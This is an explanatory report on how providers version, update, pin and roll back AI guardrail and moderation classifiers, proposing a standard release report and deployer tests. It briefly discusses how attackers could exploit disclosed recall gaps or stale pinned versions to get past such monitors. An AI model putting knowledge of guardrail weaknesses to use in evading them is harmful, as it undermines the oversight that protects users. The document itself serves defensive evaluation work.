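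Rolling back requires restoring the old settings along with the old model. In the earlier example of a fixed scale, thresholds of 0.62 on the old version and 0.81 on the new one each flagged 0.1% of benign inputs. A deployer who adopted 0.81 and then went back to the old model without resetting the threshold would flag far fewer inputs and miss more harmful ones. The deployer should therefore save the model version, thresholds, category rules and any stored embeddings as one set, and restore them together.

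### Cisco's release platform

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how Cisco releases its guardrails. Nobody can alter a version after its release, and several versions run side by side. A central program sends each customer's requests to their assigned version. Because an update never replaces a running version, engineers can release a bug fix without waiting for detection tests, and can roll back simply by sending requests to the old version again.

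A new model takes days to weeks to reach customers:

1. Cisco installs it beside the current version in a test environment and runs it on a curated set of prompts.
2. Threat analysts and the model's owners review the differences between the versions.
3. They add or change pattern-matching rules to correct systematic errors, such as repeated false positives.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode in production.
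5. The team looks for unexpected changes in what it flags, using synthetic or previously captured prompts if customers' own prompts aren't available.
6. Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually and keeps the old one ready for a rollback.

The decision to release depends on changes in recall, the overall flag rate and the false-positive rate at the operating point. Swanda and colleagues don't give the limits for these changes, or report how many releases failed the checks or how many customers had trouble despite them. They write that production use has validated the platform, but publish no figures to support this.

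The fifth step is weakest for customers who keep their prompts private. Synthetic prompts may not resemble their traffic if it is unusual, so these customers have the most reason to run their own trial.

### Model Armor's four stages

Google Cloud documents its rules for customers in more detail. Since May 25, 2026, customers of Model Armor, its guardrail service, have been able to choose a filter version. They do this in a template, which is a saved group of settings that their requests refer to. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes four stages:

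| Stage | What it means | Versions in most regions, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | The newest filters, which change often | v4 |
| Stable | The default, intended for production | v3 |
| Legacy | The previous Stable version, available for 90 more days but not for new templates | v1, v2 |
| Retired | No longer available; Stable handles the calls | none |

A deployer can pin a template to a numbered version, such as v3, or choose Latest or Stable, names that Google reassigns as versions change. Each response includes the number of the version that produced it, so deployers don't have to guess the version, as OpenAI's moderation customers did. It also includes the version's expected retirement date and, in the 30 days before that date, a warning.

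Deployers can run their own silent trial by creating a second template on Latest. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists an "inspect only" setting, which reports matches without blocking anything. The deployer sends each prompt to both templates and logs any differences in their results.

Google released v3 as Latest on May 25 and promoted it to Stable on September 18, 116 days later. Google normally promotes a version once it has been tested, is in steady daily use and has caused few problems for customers. Customers who choose Latest therefore, in effect, try out a new version before it reaches everyone on Stable.

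### What a deployer can still miss

Many deployers may be on Stable without having chosen it. The sample commands in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* don't set a version, and a template without one follows Stable. On September 18, these templates moved to v3 automatically in most regions.

Stable has also meant different versions in different regions. The version table lists v1 and v2 for separate sets of regions, which implies that before September 18 Stable was v1 in us-central1 and v2 in us-east1. A company using both would have had two different filters within the United States. After the promotion, Melbourne stayed on v1 for another week, and v1 was still Stable in Seoul in late November. A deployer in several regions should log the version in each one.

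The dates moved too, as Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* show:

| Date of note | v3 becomes Stable | v1 and v2 retire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | August 31 | November 29 | 90 days |
| September 2 | By September 25 | November 29 | As little as 65 days |
| September 18 | September 18 | December 17 | 90 days |

The note about the delay appeared two days after the original promotion date. Google later restored the full 90 days in most regions, but Melbourne, where v3 became Stable on September 25, got 83 days. Deployers should treat the published dates as estimates and check the retirement date in the responses.

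When v1 retires, a template pinned to it will switch to whichever version is Stable at the time, without producing an error. The product will stay protected, but its decisions will change without warning to anyone who hasn't read the notices. The deployer may never have tested the replacement.

Google also limits rollback. It doesn't allow new templates on a Legacy version, and it doesn't document whether a template that moved to v3 with Stable can go back to v1. The safe course is to create a spare template pinned to the current Stable number before the next promotion. Under Google's rules, that template will keep working for 90 days after the promotion.

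Choosing a version does not control every change. The filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses have no selectable versions, and software between the product and the guardrail can also change results. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the page for a plugin that connects Kong's gateway to the service, lists a September 2026 fix for guardrail plugins that had failed to extract the prompt text from some requests. After such a fix, a guardrail checks text it had not received before, so it can flag more requests even though the filter is the same.

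### Does a numbered version stay fixed?

Google's API reference describes a numbered version as "immutable", but Google Cloud's version history lists changes to v3 and v4 after their first release. Google updated v3's prompt injection filter in Singapore on June 22, and upgraded v3's filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content on July 20. On November 12, eight weeks after v4 came out, Google updated v4's prompt injection and jailbreak filter to catch more attacks.

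Google's documents don't say whether templates pinned to v3 or v4 received these changes. The word "immutable" suggests that they didn't. But the changed filters have no separate version number, such as v3.1, so a response from v3 would carry the same version number before and after July 20.

An October 9 release note is stronger evidence that pinned templates can change. It describes better detection of attacks in emails, documents and files for templates "configured with filter version v3 or later" that use the US or EU multi-region service. That wording appears to include templates pinned to v3, although it's unclear from the note whether they get the change automatically. The version history doesn't mention the change.

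According to another note, from August 25, several filters can now screen up to 65,536 tokens. No version is mentioned. The last limit given for the prompt injection filter was 10,000 tokens, so a document that used to exceed the limit could now be flagged, possibly on a pinned template too.

Google dates v1 to January 2025, but it upgraded the prompt injection filter in March 2025 and again in March 2026, before customers could choose versions. The documents don't specify which of these filters v1 contains.

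Regularly rerunning saved prompts, as suggested earlier for OpenAI's scores, will also show whether a pinned classifier has changed. The set should include borderline prompts, because a small change may not affect the results for clear-cut ones.

### What other providers mean by a version

Oracle introduced version pinning for its guardrails one day after Google, announcing it in *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026). Its version numbers have three parts, such as 1.0.1, for major changes, minor changes and patches. According to Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*, a version covers the models, prompts and thresholds, which makes it easier to restore them together.

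Oracle defines a patch as a low-risk improvement that doesn't change the meaning of existing protections. Yet version 1.0.1, a patch, improved the accuracy of content moderation and prompt injection detection, so some decisions must have changed. A deployer who asks for version "1.0" gets the newest patch automatically, and only a full number such as "1.0.0" pins the version. Pinning is especially useful here because Oracle returns only 0 or 1 for these two checks, so deployers have no threshold to adjust after an update.

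Customers on a retired Oracle version must upgrade to continue using the service. If calls to the retired version fail, the change will be easier to notice than Google's silent switch to Stable. But a product that lets prompts through whenever the guardrail returns an error would then have no guardrail.

In AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, "version" instead means a snapshot of the customer's own guardrail settings, and the page doesn't say that the underlying model is frozen with them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced two tiers, Classic and Standard, which give customers some control over the model because they choose when to move to the more capable Standard tier. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends starting with noncritical workloads. It also suggests that customers might stay on Classic if they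 haven't retested their thresholds for contextual grounding, which checks whether the source supports the answer.

Deployers who run the guardrail themselves can still have to choose between going without security fixes and accepting new detection behaviour. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) lists the contents of a release tagged "stable" for customers who run the security company's software on their own computers. The release combined fixes for three security vulnerabilities with a retrained prompt injection model and an updated moderation model. Cisco separates engineering updates from detection updates to avoid this problem.

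### The case for and against pinning

Pins give deployers time to test a new version on their own traffic, which the provider may never see. The health-information service in the earlier example would have good reason to stay on the old version while it dealt with the new false positives.

Without a pin or a list of changes, a deployer may not know whether an update has happened. In *Updates to content filtering?*, Donoher (2025) asked on a Microsoft forum about a prompt for converting incident reports into structured data, which Azure OpenAI's content filter had been flagging for self-harm about 60% of the time. Several weeks later the flags stopped, although the prompt, model and filter settings were the same. Donoher suspected a silent update and worried that another could bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator, not a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the filter had no public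 changelog. The change seems to have helped this deployer, but he couldn't plan for it.

Pinning an old version leaves a deployer exposed to its known weaknesses. Swanda and colleagues argue that attackers can bypass any detector under some conditions, so a provider has to respond before a new attack spreads widely. A deployer who stays on an old version misses that response. The provider's release notes may also help attackers, because a promise to catch more jailbreaks implies that the previous version missed some. Every extra version also costs the provider money to run.

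A deployer who kept v1 until its retirement would go without v3's improvements for 206 days, 116 before the promotion and 90 after it. Everyone on Stable also waited the first 116 days, so pinning accounts for less than half of the delay. A provider worried about delays in protection should look at how long it takes to promote a version as well as how long it lets customers stay on the old one.

Pins should expire, because deployers forget about them and the gap in protection grows with each release. Ninety days is ample for a deployer with saved prompts, who can compare two versions in a few hours and use the rest for repairs. A small deployer who starts collecting prompts only when the new version is promoted has much less time to spare. Collecting took 64 days in the earlier threshold example, which would have left one day for comparison and repairs under the shortest overlap in Google's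 September 2 schedule.

Urgent threats are the hardest case. Google may promote a version early "when critical threat protection becomes necessary", and doesn't promise a minimum period of notice. This could stop a dangerous attack quickly, but customers on Stable would also get every other change in the new version's decisions before anyone could test them properly.

Cisco handles this with a separate, faster channel for signatures, which are rules that match specific patterns of text. It writes them in YARA, a tool originally made for identifying malware. Before releasing a signature, Cisco runs it on all its stored prompts and checks what changes. If a new blocking rule matched none of a million independent benign prompts, the provider could be 95% confident that the rule would wrongly flag fewer than about three in a million similar ones. A blocking rule also can't cause new misses, because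 it only adds flags.

Signatures work best on attacks that reuse a template, and an attacker may be able to get past one by rewording the prompt. Cisco therefore uses them to protect customers while it retrains the model, and also to correct false positives. Google's customers can correct false positives themselves with exclusion rules, which Google released as a preview in September 2026. These rules exempt particular words or patterns, which may be enough to avoid a rollback.

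Fast update channels need staged release too. Swanda and colleagues cite the July 2024 failure at CrowdStrike, a security company that crashed Windows computers around the world with a content update rather than a new version of its main software. Cisco runs its signatures through a test environment, then releases them to customers gradually and keeps earlier versions ready to restore.

Swanda and colleagues don't say whether a customer can decline a signature update. A workable compromise would be a pin that freezes the model and its thresholds but not the urgent blocking rules, which would apply to everyone. Each rule would have its own number, and responses would include the model version and the number of any rule that caused a block. A deployer could then trace a new false positive to a rule and ask the provider to narrow it, without giving up the pin.

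## What a release report should contain

A version pin and 90 days' notice give a deployer time to test an update, but the provider has usually run far larger tests. Release notes rarely include those results in a form deployers can use. Sheng and Lu point out that developers judge new language models almost entirely by average accuracy, and release notes for safety classifiers also tend to focus on it. A standard report could show deployers which of their settings an update is likely to break.

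Some of the eight items below come from research on moderation services, and others come from medical software, where regulators expect manufacturers to explain updates to users. The main medical sources are the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

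| Item | Failure it would reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and why | An unnoticed update, or a policy change that looks like an error | Recommended by FDA and Pozzobon and colleagues |
| Recall and false-positive rate of both versions at the default threshold | Scores that moved while AUROC stayed level | FDA recommends reporting changes in performance; using the same threshold is proposed here |
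| Flips in both directions, by category, benign topic and language | Losses in one group that gains elsewhere offset | Hartmann and colleagues recommend results for each language; flips are proposed here |
| Score shifts, with a conversion from old thresholds to new | Private cut-offs that flag too much or too little | Proposed here, adapting Berlin's fixed scale |
| Changes to categories, inputs and output format | Rules that still run but do the wrong thing | FDA recommends describing inputs and outputs; a list of changed labels is proposed here |
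| Test data, with sample sizes and intervals | Differences due to chance, or test prompts unlike the deployer's | FDA and IMDRF recommend describing data and statistical tests; intervals for each group are proposed here |
| Known regressions | Customers who should delay the upgrade | FDA asks how manufacturers will disclose performance problems; a list of what got worse is proposed here |
| Notice, overlap and rollback terms | A forced switch before anyone has tested the new version | Pozzobon and colleagues recommend notice and Hartmann and colleagues pinned versions; FDA asks about opt-outs and rollback; a stated overlap is proposed here |

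The first item can be very short. Hartmann and colleagues point to a widely used program for testing language models. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a breaking change, and record the date and a description.

The report should include both recall and the false-positive rate because either can mislead without the other. Shire and Kim report that the Mistral-7B-Instruct update that halved a probe's recall also cut the number of harmless XSTest questions the probe flagged to 27% of the old level. Without the recall figure, that drop in false positives would look like an improvement.

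Each category may need its own threshold conversion. When Pozzobon and colleagues compared old and new Perspective scores, the average shift was 0.189 for threats but 0.046 for flirtation. A deployer who adjusted both thresholds by the same amount would get at least one of them wrong.

A release report should list changes to inputs even if the labels stay the same. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim tested, the prompt format changed along with the model, and the probes flagged 2.4, 5.2 and 10.4 times as many safe XSTest prompts. The tests couldn't separate the effect of the format from that of the new weights. The report should also state any input limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. New categories should be listed separately because, according to Ricci and colleagues, negative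 flips are most likely when an update adds classes.

### A report for the 10,000-prompt example

Here is how a provider might fill in the report for the earlier example. The overall totals and the medical figures are the same as before, and the other details are illustrative. Bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the change.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed and why | Version 2 replaces version 1. Same base model, retrained on new examples of violence and weapons requests that version 1 missed. No change of policy. |
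| Operating point at 0.50 | Recall 80.0% → 88.0% (+6.4 to +9.6 points). False-positive rate 5.0% → 6.4% (+0.8 to +2.0 points). |
| Flips | 400 negative and 450 positive; see the next table. |
| Threshold conversion | To keep flagging 5% of benign prompts, change 0.50 to 0.57; recall is then 85%. To keep flagging 1%, change 0.80 to 0.86. |
| Categories and format | No change. |
| Test data | 2,000 harmful and 8,000 benign prompts, none used in training. Two reviewers labelled each prompt without seeing either version's decision. |
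| Known regressions | Benign medical questions: false-positive rate 4% → 27% (+20.2 to +25.8 points), and still 21% at a threshold of 0.57. Self-harm: 30 new misses, though overall recall probably did not fall (−1.3 to +5.3 points). |
| Notice, overlap and rollback | Announced June 1. Default from July 1. Version 1 remains available by name until September 29, and customers can return to it until then. |

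| Group | Prompts | New misses | Corrected misses | New false positives | Corrected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 220 | 340 | 230 |
| Violence | 800 | 15 | 85 | – | – |
| Weapons | 700 | 15 | 95 | – | – |
| Self-harm | 500 | 30 | 40 | – | – |
| **Benign medical questions** | **1,000** | **–** | **–** | **240** | **10** |
| Other benign prompts | 7,000 | – | – | 100 | 220 |
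| English | 9,200 | 50 | 190 | 330 | 210 |
| Spanish | 800 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The health-information service would have seen the regression in the bold row, and the provider could then repeat the warning under known regressions. The other figures wouldn't have been enough. Based on the overall false-positive rate, the service would expect about 14 extra false positives per 1,000 questions, but the real number is 230. The language rows mix medical questions with everything else. The threshold conversion wouldn't solve the problem either, since more than a fifth of the service's questions would still be blocked.

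The warning appears only if the provider separates medical questions from other benign prompts. A provider that didn't do this could still find the problem by reading a random sample of the 340 new false positives. In a sample of 20, about 14 would be medical questions.

### Four real documents

The next table compares four published documents with the list: NVIDIA's copy of the Llama Guard 4 card, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), Google Cloud's version history for Model Armor, and Anthropic's August 2026 post on Fable 5's biology safeguards.

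| Item | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Model Armor | Fable 5 biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed and why | Yes | One sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Old and new operating points | Averages only | No | No | No |
| Flips | No | No | No | No |
| Score shifts and conversion | No | No | No | No |
| Categories and format | Current list only | Current list only | No | Topics now allowed or still blocked |
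| Test data, sizes, intervals | Described, no sizes | Named, no sizes | No | No |
| Known regressions | Visible in the figures | No | No | No |
| Notice, overlap, rollback | No | No | On another page | No |

All four omit flips, a threshold conversion, a sample size and a confidence interval. The gaps don't all matter equally. Llama Guard users can keep the old weights indefinitely, so they need less notice of updates. Fable 5's customers don't set thresholds on its classifier's scores, so a threshold conversion matters less to them.

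The Llama Guard card comes closest to the proposal because it gives the change from the previous version on the same test. It shows that recall outside English fell by two points, but it doesn't give a sample size, so a reader can't tell whether the fall is real. If 10% of decisions on harmful responses changed, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points with 700 such responses and 0.9 points with 5,000. The comparison has another weakness, which Meta discloses in the card. Llama Guard 4's recall was 20 points higher on prompts with several images, but the older model can take only one image, so Meta gave it just the last.

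OpenAI dated its document June 2, 2026, about 20 months after releasing the model. The document gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It doesn't give the same figures for the previous version, and OpenAI writes only that accuracy improved over that version across 40 languages. The only before-and-after figures are for an experiment on an earlier model. The date in the model's name suggests that the model won't change, but OpenAI doesn't promise that in the document.

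Google Cloud gives dates and reasons but describes every improvement in words, such as "higher recall for conversational inputs at a lower false positive rate". Reporting recall and the false positive rate before and after the update would specify the operating point. Only Anthropic's post names the kinds of harmless requests that the updated system handles differently, including questions about symptoms and lab results. A medical deployer could use that information, but the post covers only requests that the update helped.

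Some of the missing details are in other documents. For example, Google publishes Model Armor's retirement dates on a separate page. A release report should at least link to these documents, so that a deployer doesn't have to search several pages to learn whether an update is safe to accept.

### Declaring changes in advance: the medical precedent

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that is retrained often, so a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without new authorisation, provided it follows the plan's tests.

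According to FDA, a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will happen, and whether every device will get the same one.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, release it and inform users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

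The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. This guards against losses that build up slowly. If a provider allowed recall to fall by two points at each update and compared each version only with the one before it, recall could drop 12 points over six updates without any test failing.

If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out. One of the guidance's examples is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must show a significant fall in false alarms and keep sensitivity (another name for recall) within a fixed margin of the original device's. If retraining also enabled the software to predict instability before it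 began, the maker would need a new authorisation to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

A classifier provider could set similar limits. Suppose the provider in the example had declared that recall must not fall by more than two points in any harm category and the false-positive rate must not rise by more than one point for any benign topic. A category or topic would pass only if its whole confidence interval stayed within the limit. Self-harm would pass, because its interval goes no lower than −1.3 points. Medical questions would fail by a wide margin, and the provider would have to fix the problem before releasing version 2.

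The guidance also comes close to recommending a report of flips. FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun stored patient data on the updated model, and whether it will tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to rerun a customer's saved prompts and report which decisions changed.

These details come from the December 2024 guidance. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers the agency's three main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can make its device illegal to sell.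 Rules for newer systems are still developing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

The precedent has limits. A medical plan covers specific changes within a device's original purpose. A guardrail's provider can't list next month's jailbreaks, but it can still declare what an update must not damage. The bigger difference is that the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer uses it, while a classifier provider that published its own criteria could quietly relax them after a bad result. Large customers could prevent this by writing the criteria into their contracts.

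### Cost, secrecy and the wrong incentives

IMDRF, the international forum of medical device regulators, warns that plans for future updates take longer to prepare, raise initial costs and can delay a product's launch, though it expects them to save work later. If the provider already has a labelled test set, a release report takes much less time and money, because it only has to compare the two versions' results on each prompt, which requires no new labels.

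Covering enough groups takes the most work. By the earlier figure, detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes 1,170 benign prompts, so 20 topics would need 23,400. Collecting these is a burden for a small company, but the provider does it once, and otherwise every deployer would have to find the same problem separately. The level of detail in the report can also vary with the stakes. IMDRF recommends matching the detail of a plan to the risk or complexity of the change, and suggests that a simple release note may be enough for minor updates, while major ones call for advance warning.

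A more serious worry is that attackers will read the report too. Even if the report omits the missed prompts, low recall in a narrow category could show an attacker where to start. Most of the report carries little of this risk, though. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning that a guardrail blocks too many medical questions, and they can already test a public guardrail by sending it prompts. But they get no feedback from a monitor that reports silently, so they would learn more from its published recall.

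The provider can publish false positives in detail but report misses only by broad category. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, it could state only that recall didn't fall by more than a set margin, and give the details to trusted evaluators. The FDA similarly lets manufacturers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public documents. If the provider withholds details about misses, however, deployers can't compensate for weaknesses they don't know about.

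Test data are easier to protect, because a report needs counts, not prompts. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores contains record identifiers instead of the texts. That works for public datasets, where readers can look up the originals, but not for customers' private prompts. For those, a provider should publish totals and combine any groups small enough to identify a customer. Readers then have to trust the provider's labels unless an outside auditor with access to the prompts checks them. Hartmann and colleagues recommend auditors independent of a tool's maintainers.

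Keeping the test set private also protects the results from the provider's own developers. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep test data away from the people who train the model, and asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent bias.

The hardest objection is that if customers judge releases by their negative flips, providers will try to reduce that number, and the easiest way is to change as little as possible. Suppose the old version makes 800 errors. One candidate breaks 20 decisions and fixes 20, so it still makes 800. Another breaks 100 and fixes 500, so it makes 400. A customer who compared only negative flips would choose the first, although the second is far better for most users.

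Reporting flips in both directions, next to recall and the false-positive rate, makes this kind of gaming visible. Providers should also set a limit on flips for each important group, rather than one limit on the total. This protects the people who would be harmed and leaves the provider free to make large improvements elsewhere. The report should also include recall on the attack that prompted the update. Some pressure to preserve old decisions will remain, but at present the pressure to improve average scores pushes almost entirely toward changing them.

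### A short version, and private tests

A small team can cover the essentials in one paragraph:

> Version 2 replaces version 1 on July 1 to catch violence and weapons requests that version 1 missed. At the default threshold, recall rises from 80% to 88% on 2,000 harmful prompts, and the false-positive rate rises from 5.0% to 6.4% on 8,000 benign ones. The update corrects 450 errors and introduces 400 new ones, 240 of them on 1,000 benign medical questions. Categories and format are unchanged, and version 1 remains available by name until September 29.

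This leaves out the threshold conversion and most groups, so deployers with strict cut-offs or unusual traffic would still need to run their own tests. But it includes the worst regression, and a team that already had the results could write it in an hour.

Deployers don't have to wait for providers to adopt any of this. Besides comparing the two versions on saved prompts, they can run four quick tests without sharing the results:

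1. **Check the forecast.** Multiply the reported change for the nearest group by the product's traffic. A service with 1,000 medical questions a day should expect about 230 more false positives. If a trial run gives a very different number, the provider's test prompts don't resemble the service's own.
2. **Check the conversion.** Score 2,000 benign prompts with the new version at the converted threshold. If the target rate is 5%, about 100 should reach it, and chance will usually keep the count between 81 and 119.
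3. **Check the rules.** Send a few examples from every category through the whole product and confirm that it does the right thing with each one, such as showing a helpline number.
4. **Check the way back.** Before the switch, save the old version's results on a few hundred prompts. Afterwards, call the old version by name and compare. If the results differ by more than its normal variation between runs, the pin isn't restoring the classifier that the deployer tested.

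If the deployer runs the classifier itself, the prompts for all four tests can stay on its own systems. The provider of a hosted service will see them, so a deployer that wants to reuse a test set should check whether the provider may train on it.
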